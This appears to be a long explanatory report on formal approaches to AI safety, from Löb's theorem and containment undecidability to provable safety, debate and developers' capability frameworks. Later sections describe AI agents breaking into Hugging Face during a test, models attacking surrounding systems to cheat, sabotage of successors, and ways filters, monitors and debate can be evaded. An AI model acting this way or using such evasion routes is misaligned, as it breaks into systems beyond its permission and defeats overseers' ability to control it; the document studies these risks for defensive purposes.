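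The proof uses a sentence *S* that means "if *S* is provable, then *P*". Logicians know how to write such self-referring sentences in arithmetic.

1. If the system could prove *S*, it could also prove that *S* is provable. Together these give *P*.
2. The system can follow step 1 itself, so it proves "if *S* is provable, then *P* is provable".
3. By assumption, it also proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*". Combining this with step 2 gives "if *S* is provable, then *P*".
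4. That sentence is *S*, so the system has now proved *S*.
5. By step 1, it proves *P*.

Now let *P* be "0 = 1". If A could prove that all proofs in its own system were reliable, it could prove "if '0 = 1' is provable, then 0 = 1", and so it could prove that 0 = 1. A consistent machine therefore can't prove that its own system is reliable in general, only that it is reliable for conclusions the machine can already prove. A would have to check each of B's actions itself, which defeats the purpose of building B to work out things A can't.

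The problem extends beyond machines that build successors. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine considering a change to its program can't even affirm that its reasoning was sound before the change. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same obstacle in several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent when agents can reason about self-referential sentences.

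Researchers have found several partial solutions. A can build a B with weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one reliable, but then each generation can prove less than its parent. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting B think but not act, and using it as an assistant for proving theorems. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its program it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics* presents two alternative logics that it says avoid the obstacle.

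A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper*, a 2013 guide by MIRI's Nate Soares, proposed a simpler approach in which A requires B never to act without a proof of safety and never to build a machine that lacks the same restriction. This passes on the rule, but A still can't prove that a machine following it will be safe. The commenter also noted that the machines could never improve their basic logic.

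The difficulty also remains when computing power is limited. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) lists Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources, which he used to study when programs that can read each other's code will cooperate.

Another way around the obstacle is for agents to reason with probabilities instead of proofs. The researcher Stuart Armstrong noticed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for such agents. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to sketch results for agents that follow Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory*. An agent of this kind does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation.

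The simplest result concerns an agent that chooses its whole plan at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the agent's reward depends only on what it does, not on how its program works. For any plan in which the agent rewrites itself, another plan produces the same behaviour without the rewriting. Both earn the same reward, so the agent never has a reason to prefer the plan that changes its program.

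Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because no powerful agent could plan for every possible situation in advance. A more realistic agent makes each choice when it comes up, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a green and a red button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it believes its other choice is red with probability *p*, it expects 5*p* dollars from red and 10(1 − *p*) from green. When *p* is above 2/3, it presses red, although green both times would have paid twice as much. An agent like this might benefit from rewriting itself.

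Demski and colleagues can prove that the agent won't want to change itself if they assume that such failures never happen. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and say that such results are still far from yielding much practical advice. Today's AI systems also don't choose actions by proving theorems, so Löb's theorem doesn't directly describe how they could fail.

A complete solution would still solve only half the problem, because a machine that perfectly preserved its goal through a thousand generations would preserve a bad goal just as well. If the accountant's machine started out caring only about *a*, all its successors would too.

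### Why MIRI changed course

According to MIRI, its founders set out in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they thought more intelligent machines would be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this belief was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such machines safe. In 2017 it started a new programme that involved more engineering, and said it would also continue its work on agent foundations.

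The new programme, begun in 2017, tried to develop a way of building AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. He also thought progress was too slow for the time they had. His judgement was about this programme and does not show that Löb's theorem makes safe AI impossible.

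In 2023, MIRI made public policy and communication its main priorities. Its leaders had lost hope that alignment researchers would finish in time. Some were surprised by how good GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were, and politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than the leaders expected. By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) described an extinction-level catastrophe as "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend the most advanced AI research.

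Soares, now MIRI's president, still argues for this. In Exame's *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), he proposes that the United States and China treat advanced AI chips like nuclear weapons material, with known locations and international monitoring. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026) reports that he wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI and would prefer researchers to work on specialised systems, such as those for cancer research. He puts the chance of extinction from AI within ten years above 50%, but doesn't think it is inevitable.

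Soares also told Exame that today's AI systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. Under the omnipotence test, safety that depends on a lack of ability counts as a bug. MIRI once hoped to fix the bug by designing a better machine, and now hopes to stop anyone from building the machine until somebody knows how to fix the bug. Both are attempts to remove the adversary, but a moratorium has to work against companies and governments that may evade it.

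One MIRI staff member disagreed with the change, arguing that research was the institute's greater long-term advantage and should remain a substantial focus. A commenter on the announcement estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them starting from similar assumptions. Physicists also shared an assumption when they spent decades looking for the ether, which Einstein showed they didn't need. MIRI's experience is good evidence that the problem is hard for the people who tried it, but weaker evidence about approaches nobody has tried.

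### Karnofsky and the danger of relying on a theory

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, in his 2012 essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. He imagined that its researchers had built a superintelligence with a goal they believed to be Friendly, and that a hundred leading experts had checked their argument. If the researchers then let it reshape the world as it saw fit, he thought the chance of disaster would be above 90%, because people often make mistakes when they rely on a complicated theory they have never tested.

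Karnofsky therefore thought developers should build tools instead of agents. Google Maps works out a good route and shows it to the driver, but doesn't take control of the car. Similarly, a superintelligent tool could show people its best plan and let them decide whether to follow it.

Yudkowsky replied that a tool also has to search possible plans and decide which to recommend. If a plan is too complicated for people to understand, they have to trust the tool's ranking. In the office, a tool that considered only *a* would recommend spending all 100 hours guarding files. The accountant would reject that plan because he could see it left no time for tax returns, but he might accept a plan whose drawbacks were harder to see.

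Karnofsky's proposal still has the advantage that a tool has less access than an agent, and a person has a chance to notice a mistake before it does damage. His objection to trusting a single theory also supports the fallback barriers that Arbital recommends. It is a weaker objection to the omnipotence test, because designers can use the test to find faults without giving a machine unlimited power. They would be wrong to treat passing the test as permission to give a machine that power.

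Karnofsky later took the risk from AI much more seriously. Open Philanthropy, a funder he helped establish, gave $4.38 million of the donations MIRI reported for 2020.

### Pope and the missing enemy

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, disputes the comparison between AI safety and computer security in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). A hacker looks for weak points in a defence, whereas the process that trains a neural network adjusts numbers to improve a score, without thinking about how to defeat the developers. Pope therefore argues that the long record of hackers breaking into supposedly secure computers is weak evidence that developers will fail to train a safe AI.

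Rare faults are much more dangerous when somebody is looking for them. Suppose a trained machine behaves badly in one situation out of a million. If it meets 1,000 random situations a day, the first failure will take about three years on average. An opponent who could search for such a situation might cause the failure on the first day.

Defenders of the non-adversarial principle can agree with nearly all of this. They also want a machine that doesn't look for weak points, and they disagree with Pope mainly about whether ordinary training will produce one. A machine can also do harm without being an enemy. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot takes resources from whatever its goal leaves out so it can use them for what the goal includes, and the goal gives no weight to whether anyone is hurt.

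One of Pope's answers to such worries is that developers shouldn't reward an AI for bad actions. This is sound advice when they can recognise a bad action. If the accountant checks only how well the machine guards his files, he will unintentionally reward it for neglecting the tax returns. A commenter on Pope's essay worried instead that somebody might reward an AI for bad actions on purpose. Pope's argument is about developers trying to make a safe machine, so this worry belongs in an ordinary threat model with a human adversary.

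### Does the test ask too much?

Engineers design a bridge for the heaviest traffic they expect plus a safety margin, not for an infinite load. An AI that will never be omnipotent might likewise be safe enough without passing the omnipotence test. One commenter on *Robustness to Scale* noted that even when a property of a complex system looks the same at every scale, it usually holds only over a limited range. Another worried that people would reject useful ideas for not working at every level of ability.

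Yudkowsky rejects the charge that he demands perfection. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he says he would accept any method with a significant chance of leaving any survivors. He adds that the problem isn't impossible in principle, and imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing simple ideas that work. The omnipotence test doesn't demand perfect behaviour either, since a machine can pass by detecting that something strange has happened and shutting itself down.

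A better reason to be cautious about comparing an AI with a bridge is that engineers know roughly how much lorries weigh, but nobody knows how capable an AI system will become. A bridge also doesn't attract heavier lorries by being strong, whereas the owners of a successful AI may give it more to do. A safety margin that was generous when the AI was installed could therefore disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

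It is also very hard to show that a real system passes. The accountant could apply the test to his machine because he had written its goal in one line. Developers train a modern AI system on huge amounts of data, and they can't read its goals off the resulting numbers. They can sometimes show that a design would fail, but good behaviour from a weak system doesn't show that its design would pass.

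For these reasons, the test is more useful for finding out what a system's safety depends on than for deciding whether anyone may use it. The machine that counts only *a* fails the test, but if it can move no more than ten hours from an even split, the accountant loses only 0.5% of the value and might reasonably keep the machine. He would then know that the ten-hour limit protects him, and that he has to find out whether the machine, or anyone who works for him, could raise it.

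## What can be proved about a machine of unlimited ability

The accountant can keep his flawed machine if he is sure that nothing will raise its ten-hour limit. A proof would serve him better than a good track record, because it would cover untested situations and would still hold if the machine turned out to be cleverer than he thought. Some computer scientists argue that no such proof can exist for a superintelligence, while others argue that proof is the only way to control one.

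### A harm-checker for every program

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) starts from the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a program will eventually halt or run forever on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve this problem correctly for every program and input.

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a program called Harm, which always answers correctly whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. They show that it can't exist:

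1. Suppose that Harm exists.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* finishes, does something that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people exactly when *T* halts on *I*.
4. Harm could therefore tell us whether *T* halts, for every *T* and *I*. Turing proved that no program can do this, so the supposition must be false.

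For example, let *T* look for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. HaltHarm runs *T* and burns the tax file if *T* stops. The file is safe only if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which mathematicians have suspected since the 1740s but never proved. A perfect harm-checker would have to settle that question and every other question of the same form.

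To apply the theorem to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine could run any program, including programs that harm people. They call it containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. They conclude that no strategy can do this, because it would need Harm, which the theorem rules out.

### What the theorem leaves open

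The proof doesn't depend on the machine's intelligence. *T* could be a student's homework, and the theorem applies to phone apps as much as to a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are rightly confident that none of them will start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from the theorem.

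The theorem shows that no single checker works for all programs, but it doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to check. If the accountant deletes the line that burns the file, he doesn't need to know anything about primes to see that the rest of HaltHarm is harmless.

One of the paper's comparisons, the *busy beaver* problem, illustrates the difference. The problem asks how much a very simple abstract computer can write before it halts, and no general method can answer it for computers of every size. In 2016 the record for machines with five internal states was 47,176,870 steps before halting, and about 40 others seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining cases and confirmed the record with a computer-checked proof. There are about 17 trillion five-state machines, so a problem with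 no general solution can still be solved for a very large number of cases. Nobody has solved it for six-state machines.

The paper's definition of containment also excludes a cautious checker that refuses every program it can't prove harmless. Such a checker would refuse HaltHarm with the search for primes until somebody settled the question about even numbers. It would also refuse some harmless programs, so it would not count as containment. The accountant might be happy with it anyway, because losing the work of a wrongly refused program is better for him than risking the file.

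How much work he loses depends on whether the checker can accept useful programs. Alfonseca and colleagues think it could not. *Formal verification*, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its requirements, works only for restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling. They argue that a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose programming language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. This seems unavoidable to them if the machine is to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

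This is an argument about usefulness, not a theorem. A general-purpose language can express programs that nobody can analyse, but a programmer can also use it to write one that plainly stops after ten steps. The point about inputs is stronger, because a checker can't try every state of the world and would need an argument that covers them all.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the theorem but not the pessimism in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They give a more direct proof, in which a rogue program contains a copy of the checker, runs that copy on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. But engineers don't have to accept rogue programs. They can build an unlimited number of systems by starting from small parts that they have proved safe and joining them only in ways that preserve the proof.

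The simplest such system is a filter, in which a second program, the judge, inspects each of the machine's outputs before it leaves the system. If the judge rejects an output, the system sends a harmless stock reply instead. The system also has to stop the machine after a fixed number of steps, because a machine that never finishes produces no output to inspect. The system therefore never releases an output that the judge would reject, however clever the machine is.

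This moves the difficulty to the judge, as Melo and colleagues concede. They also warn that a guarantee about single outputs may not hold when another program runs the machine in a loop. A machine could leak the tax file one letter at a time, and no single letter would look harmful. Forcing a machine to halt also doesn't make it practical to check. If its input is 1,000 bits long, a tester could in principle try all 2^1000 inputs, or about 10^301, but by Lloyd's limit the whole universe can have performed only about 10^120 operations so far. Engineers would have to design the machine so that there is a proof much shorter than trying every input.

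### Getting the proof from the machine

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that AI should find these proofs. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Finding the list can be extremely hard, but a checker only has to confirm that each step follows the rules. A superintelligence might write a proof that no person could have found, but it can't make an invalid step valid, so people can use its proofs without trusting its goals. This also avoids Löb's obstacle, because people need a proof about one program at a time, not a proof that everything the machine proves is true.

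Tegmark and Omohundro want to build this check into hardware that would run only *proof-carrying code*. This is software that comes with a proof that it meets a *specification*, a formal statement of what a system must or must not do. In their example, terrorists ask an AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. The design software, the computer chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plan could fail at any stage.

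They expect neural networks to help discover algorithms and proofs, but not to be the programs people end up running, because a network's inner workings are too messy to verify. Developers would have to convert what a network had learned into ordinary code, which is a demanding requirement because today's most capable systems are neural networks.

Mathematicians already accept proofs from machines in this way. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof for a question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a small program called a kernel check proofs. Sothanaphan (2026) then translated it into ordinary mathematics in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. Anyone with a copy of Lean could confirm the proof before understanding it.

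Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the question people meant to ask. This problem concerns whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* for which *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *a* + *b* is larger than *n* by a certain margin. If *a* can equal *n*, both expressions become *n*!*b*! and the answer is trivial, so the statement needs a condition that keeps *a* and *b* well below *n*. Without that condition, Lean would accept the trivial proof.

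Language models can also write programs together with proofs. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cites a test by Bursuc and colleagues (2025) on 12,504 specifications. Off-the-shelf models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Every task came with a finished specification, which is often the hardest part to write for a machine acting in the world.

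### World model, specification and verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out what a proof about such a machine would need. They think testing is not enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Testers can miss a fault, and an opponent may be better than they are at finding it.

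Their framework has three parts, and each can be weak or strong.

| Part | Purpose | A weak version | The most ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts what the AI's actions would do | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | States which effects are acceptable | The intuitions of human judges | Everything people might want, in every context |
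| Verifier | Shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

Suppose the accountant lets a machine decide how to store copies of the tax file. The world model gives each disk a 2% chance of failing in a year, independently of the others. The specification requires the chance of losing every copy to stay below 0.1%. The machine proposes two disks, and the verifier approves because the chance of both failing is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. It doesn't matter how the machine thought of the plan or whether anyone can understand its reasoning.

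But if both disks are in an office with a 1% chance of burning down each year, the real chance of losing the file is just over 1%. The proof is correct, but its assumptions leave out fire.

People are harder to model than disks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could list everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the proof should hold for every item. The Dolev-Yao proof treats its attacker the same way. This approach would work even against a partner with unlimited intelligence, as long as the list included everything he could do.

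They also allow for mistakes in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For a 365-day plan, an error rate of one in a thousand per day guarantees only about a 69% chance of safety, while one in a million guarantees about 99.96%. The accountant has a strong guarantee only if he has good evidence that ε is tiny.

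Writing the specification can be just as hard. A rule against harmful advice needs a definition of harm, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler substitute may work in normal situations and fail once a machine optimises for it, as the accountant's *a* did. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with narrower requirements, such as a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens. That requirement is much easier to state, but it wouldn't cover a new pathogen.

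### A correct kernel on a leaky processor

The operating-system kernel seL4 shows what proof can achieve for real software. A kernel is the core of an operating system and decides which programs can use which parts of memory. In 2009 seL4's developers proved that its code does what its specification requires. In HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, one of them a helicopter that can carry a crew.

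According to ARIA, the proof took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At that rate, a system with ten million lines would need about 29,000 person-years, and the real figure would probably be higher because proofs have tended to get disproportionately harder as systems grow.

Suppose the accountant and his former partner rent space on the same computer, and a verified kernel never lets the partner's program read the accountant's memory. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast store called a cache. The accountant's program uses one part of the cache if a secret bit is 1 and another part if it is 0, pushing out whatever the partner had stored there. The partner then times how long he takes to read his own data back. He learns the secret bit from which part is slow, and by repeating this he can learn a whole key.

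The partner has never read any memory that didn't belong to him. The theorem about memory is still true, but it doesn't rule out the leak, because its model describes what the memory contains and not how long it takes to read. *seL4* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) proves a stronger result about keeping information from passing between programs, but that proof also leaves out timing. Engineers can reduce the leak by giving each program its own part of the cache or by clearing the cache when the processor switches programs, but they need a model that includes time to prove that this works.

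Attackers can also break an assumption about the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have hacked some formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same row of memory so many times that bits in neighbouring rows flip. A proof that the program never writes to those rows doesn't prevent this.

ARIA proposes extending the proofs downwards from source code to the compiled program, the processor's instructions and eventually the circuit design. This is worth doing because each extra layer rules out whole classes of attack. But the lowest layer always depends on measurements of a physical object. A valid proof has no error to find, so an adversary with unlimited intelligence would look for a difference between the object and the model of it used in the proof.

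### ARIA's programme in 2026

In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that has guided ARIA's programme since May 2026, programme director Ammann explains how its aims have changed. The original version, from early 2024, aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that check its safety. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page adds that rapid progress had disproved the programme's hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Gatekeepers can't protect people from openly available models, because anyone can run those models without one.

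ARIA also cancelled a plan to train specialised AI for the programme and moved £18 million into general tools for modelling and proof. David Dalrymple, then the director, said in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

The £59 million programme is due to end in late 2027, and its applications now focus on cybersecurity. It is putting £22 million into eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals set out eight-week cycles in which a team spends six weeks building and verifying something, an independent group spends a week attacking it, and the last week is for review. ARIA wants the attacks because a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may omit real attacks, and the parts everyone trusts may rest on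 false assumptions. The first projects were due to start in September 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well the approach works on large systems.

A defender facing a perfect searcher usually doesn't know all the searcher's options. ARIA thinks the defender can know them for "pure cyber" attacks, which consist only of sending bits through wires. If engineers can specify everything a program may do and prove that it does nothing else, "there is nothing left for the attacker to find".

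That definition leaves out persuasion, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks such as timing. ARIA itself estimates that pure cyber accounts for only 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, but that specification would allow in a partner who talked the cleaner into giving him a password, because the password is valid.

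### Objections to proving safety

Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible. Goertzel thinks a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories, and that any design simple enough to prove safe might need an impossible amount of computing power. Yampolskiy also quotes others who think no one can offer guarantees for a system that keeps learning in an unknown environment.

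Dalrymple and colleagues have a good answer about physics. Current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and a specification can require the machine to stay within those conditions. They think the bigger problem is facts that physics alone does not provide. Whether a molecule is poisonous, for example, depends on details of human cells that have to be measured.

They give several replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. One is that a machine could reliably carry out the complicated plans in the frightening scenarios only if the world were predictable enough to model. This isn't quite right, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while the defender's model has to cover every plan the attacker might choose. The attacker can also steer towards the predictable parts of the world, as professional pinball players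 do.

Another reply, and the best argument for the method, is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Someone who reads the accountant's model can ask why it leaves out fire, but such an omission is much harder to notice in a general feeling that the files are safe.

The model is harder to read when a machine has learned it from data. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone don't make such a model safe. Errors in its observations, memory or feedback can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model is updated. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build a simplified, formally analysable model as they learn, and cites work that measures how much the simplified model differs from the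 original.

A model's low average error may still be misleading when a powerful machine chooses the plan. Suppose a million plans pass the verifier, and ten of them, or one in 100,000, pass only because the model is wrong. If those ten also look the most profitable, because they skip a precaution that the model wrongly treats as unnecessary, the machine will choose one of them, and the chosen plan will be unsafe. A machine that searches better is more likely to find and choose such a plan. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend models that deliberately overestimate what could go wrong, and monitors that check for mismatches between the model and reality. Both should help, although monitors help only if the mismatch shows before the harm is done.

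A small checker removes the need to trust the AI only for the proof itself. Ammann points out that as machines take over the proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully. She leaves open how much AI can help if it turns out to be poorly aligned. A machine that drafts a 10,000-line specification has many more chances to mislead the auditor than one that can only submit a proof.

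### Debate when nobody can write a specification

The accountant may want advice on whether his client should settle, and he can't write a formal specification of good advice. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. The idea comes from interactive proofs, but in a debate the opponent chooses which claims to question, until the dispute comes down to something the judge can check.

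Suppose the question is whether the first player can force a win in a long board game. One debater plays first and the other plays second. If both play perfectly, the judge only has to see who wins. Irving and colleagues showed that debates with perfect players can settle any question in PSPACE, the same set that a verifier with random coins can check. A judge who hears only one side can settle only questions whose answers have short proofs.

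Even an honest machine might need an impossibly long time to play perfectly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses this problem. Suppose a review of the client's records takes a million small steps, some of which need human judgement, such as deciding whether a signature looks genuine. One machine gives its result for every step, the other disputes one step, and the accountant checks only that step. The honest machine has to do little more work than the review itself requires, even if its opponent can do exponentially more.

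The theorem assumes that someone can break the question into steps like these and that the accountant judges individual steps correctly. If the review uses random samples or uncertain judgements, the theorem also assumes that small errors in them have only a limited effect on the final answer.

A dishonest debater can present an argument whose flaw neither debater can find. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls this the problem of obfuscated arguments. An honest opponent may be sure that one of 1,000 steps is wrong but not know which one to show the judge.

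*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) lets the opponent give probabilities instead. The first machine divides its claim into smaller claims, and the second, its opponent, estimates how likely each one is to be true. The first machine must then dispute one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. The second machine can cast doubt on an argument this way without finding the flaw. If the conclusion needs all 1,000 steps and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance of being right.

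But if the estimates rise to 99.99%, the chance that the whole argument is right rises to about 90%, and it may be impossible to tell which estimate is better. The 2025 theorem therefore requires *stability*, which means roughly that at least one argument for the right answer reaches the same conclusion when the estimates change slightly. Nobody knows how many important questions have arguments like this.

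All these theorems also assume that the debaters play well, that each tries to beat the other, and that they can influence the judge only through the debate. Training may not produce machines like that. For example, if both machines would benefit from an internet connection and one argues that the judge should provide it, the other has a reason to lose the debate on purpose.

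## Which AI threats developers and regulators treat as addressable

Companies release powerful AI systems without waiting for proofs. The leading developers have instead written frameworks that list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each ability calls for. They can then assess what a particular model can do, which is easier than working out how to stop an adversary of unknown strength.

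### From a scenario to a safeguard

The developer starts with a scenario in which a model contributes to serious harm. The developer then decides what level of ability would make the scenario dangerous and what safeguards a model at that level would need, and tests the model.

Suppose a software company worries that its model could help the former partner break into the accountant's computer. The company builds a copy of the computer and tells the model to attack it. If the model gets in without human help, it has crossed the threshold, and the company won't sell the model until it reliably refuses such requests.

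OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

A design basis threat sets an upper limit on the attacker, whereas a capability threshold sets a lower limit, above which the developer must start taking precautions. A model far beyond OpenAI's Critical threshold still counts as Critical, so OpenAI has to judge whether its safeguards are strong enough for each new model at that level.

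### How OpenAI handled Astra

A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached this level. Further tests settled the question. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks on known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On this test, Astra did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

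Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's isolation and ran commands on the underlying computer. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that Astra was its first Critical model.

The announcement covers two adversaries, a malicious user and the model itself. To counter malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests, added filters and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

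If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915^10) of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance would be over 99%. So the training helps against someone who tries a few times, but OpenAI also needs the filters and has to notice people who keep trying.

OpenAI was concerned about the second adversary because of an incident that summer, in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI later gave models very hard tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but a lack of observed failures can't show that the true rate is zero. A model that misbehaved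 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent tests in a row.

OpenAI added monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that the monitors might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing.

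The framework also affected development. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and kept one large training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards.

The case shows that a company can treat even a very capable model as an addressable threat, because refusals, restricted access and monitoring reduce the chance of harm. But OpenAI ran most of the tests it reported and decided for itself that the remaining risk was low enough for release.

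### Anthropic's thresholds

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| What AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as today's, including filters and security controls | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
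| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Extend protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same case for well-funded groups, probably with security close to RAND's SL4 |
| Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or help double the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, research much stronger security and test the models' alignment | Make the case for state-backed teams, malicious insiders and the AI models themselves, probably with security close to SL4 |

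The two weapons thresholds describe human adversaries and what they lack. In the first, a typical adversary has an undergraduate science degree. In the second, the adversary is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, but none of the few hundred specialists who could guide the work. The model is dangerous if it can take the place of those specialists and the resulting weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

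Anthropic compares such a team with one that has only the AI models of 2023. This fixed starting point makes it easier to notice small gains that build up across models. A company that compared each new model only with the last could approve ten in a row that each added a little, without noticing how much they had added in total.

A fourth threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that might be able to sabotage important work. Inside an AI company, such a system could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence that they are safe.

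The research threshold is harder to apply. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At twice that pace, they would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The threshold also requires that AI doing research or engineering plausibly account for much of the change, and that continuing the trend seem likely to bring even faster progress.

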